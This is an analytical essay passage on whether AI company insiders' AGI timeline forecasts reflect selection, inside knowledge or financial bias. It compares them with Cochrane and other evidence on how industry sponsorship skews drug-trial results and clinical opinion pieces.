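Selection alone can produce a large difference between forecasts made inside and outside AGI companies. Suppose researchers' honest estimates run evenly from 2030 to 2070, and everyone who expects AGI before 2040 goes to work for an AGI company. The median will be 2035 inside the companies and 2055 outside, a gap of 20 years, even though nobody has changed an estimate to please an employer. Averaging everyone's dates corrects for this, but ignoring the companies' staff does not, because the people outside are a selected group too.

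Inside knowledge would be a reason to give a forecaster more weight. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in effective altruism, says the main strength of AI company leaders' forecasts is that their companies can see the next generation of models. It judges that these leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

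Disinterested experts have also made errors, often by underestimating progress. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. By the end of November 2026, AI had solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The panel's median expert also substantially underestimated progress on a coding benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. So a reader who replaces the executives' dates with those of neutral experts avoids the bias that comes from having a stake, but may underestimate progress.

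Inside knowledge, however, can explain only some of the difference between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts. If company staff see a new model six months before everyone else, outsiders should catch up with them six months later. Outsiders have moved towards the insiders. Sarma and colleagues report that over five years the dates from surveys, prediction markets and projections of computing power all became substantially earlier. The insiders may have known something first, or the companies' confidence may have swayed outsiders. But early access to models cannot account for a persistent twenty-year gap between a chief executive's forecast and the median expert's, which would have to come from a different reading of the same evidence, selection, or bias.

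Accurate short-term forecasts do not show which reading is right. Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with what happened and found that people who expected AGI early had done about as well as people who expected it late.

A better test would follow the same people as they join and leave AI companies. If their predicted dates become earlier when they receive shares and later when they sell them, bias is the likely explanation, whereas selection is more likely if the dates were already early when they applied for the job. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could eventually allow this comparison if enough of them change jobs.

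### What sponsorship does to drug research

Medicine has much better evidence on how far a financial stake shifts what people report, because companies and independent researchers have both tested many drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with other studies. The sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

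Sloppy methods don't explain the difference. On the standard checks for bias, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they did better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. A reader of a sponsored study should therefore rely more on the data than on the summary, and the same applies to a company's report on its own model.

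In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared psychiatric trials of the same drugs with different sponsors, to test whether manufacturers' trials show better results only because manufacturers sponsor trials of better drugs. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker funded, but in one of three trials with other funding. Oostrom finds that publication bias, in which unfavourable results are never published, is an important part of the explanation.

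Forecasts are less like trials than like the articles in which doctors give their opinions. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020) covers these as well:

| Type of document | How many times as often authors with a financial conflict favoured the product | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
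| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

These ratios suggest which row of the earlier table an executive might belong in. The reader expected the neutral expert to say "soon" 30% of the time. If a stake made the executive say it 1.27 times as often, the ratio for drug results, he would say it 38% of the time. His incentive would then determine about 12% of his statements, and hearing "soon" from him would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 39%. If the ratio for opinion pieces applied, his incentive would determine about 69% of his statements, and the reader's estimate would rise only to about 23%.

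The difference between 39% and 23% is large, and the evidence on opinion pieces is too imprecise to narrow it. Its confidence interval extends from no bias in favour of the product to a bias so strong that an executive would always say "soon".

The comparison with medicine also fails in several ways. A drug trial produces measurements that limit what its sponsor can report, but no measurement limits a forecast date for AGI until that date has passed, which suggests that bias could be worse in forecasts than in trials. Most people who write medical opinion pieces are doctors with a consulting fee, while the head of an AI company may have most of his wealth in its shares.

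An AI company doesn't always gain from predicting that AGI will arrive soon, unlike a drug manufacturer, which always gains when its drug looks effective. Predicting AGI in two years can attract regulators as well as investors, and can embarrass the company if the prediction is wrong.

In medicine, researchers can compare sponsored trials with independent trials of the same drug. AGI forecasts have no result to be compared with yet, so nobody can calculate how much executives overstate AGI's nearness. Even in medicine, a gap between sponsored and independent trials doesn't show that the independent ones are right.

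Professional interests might matter as well as financial ones. Cochrane found one study of them, in which guidelines were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening if their authors included radiologists, who read the scans. The study covered only 12 guidelines, and its confidence interval again includes no effect. But it is a reason to discount somewhat the claims of critics whose field would gain importance if they were right, such as linguists who argue that AI doesn't understand language.

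Medicine's main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record what they will measure before they know the result. Oostrom's findings suggest that it may reduce the effect of sponsorship. Company leaders could do the same by publishing the probability they give to AGI arriving in each year, using a definition that someone else would apply. Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That independence is becoming hard to achieve even for them, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their report.
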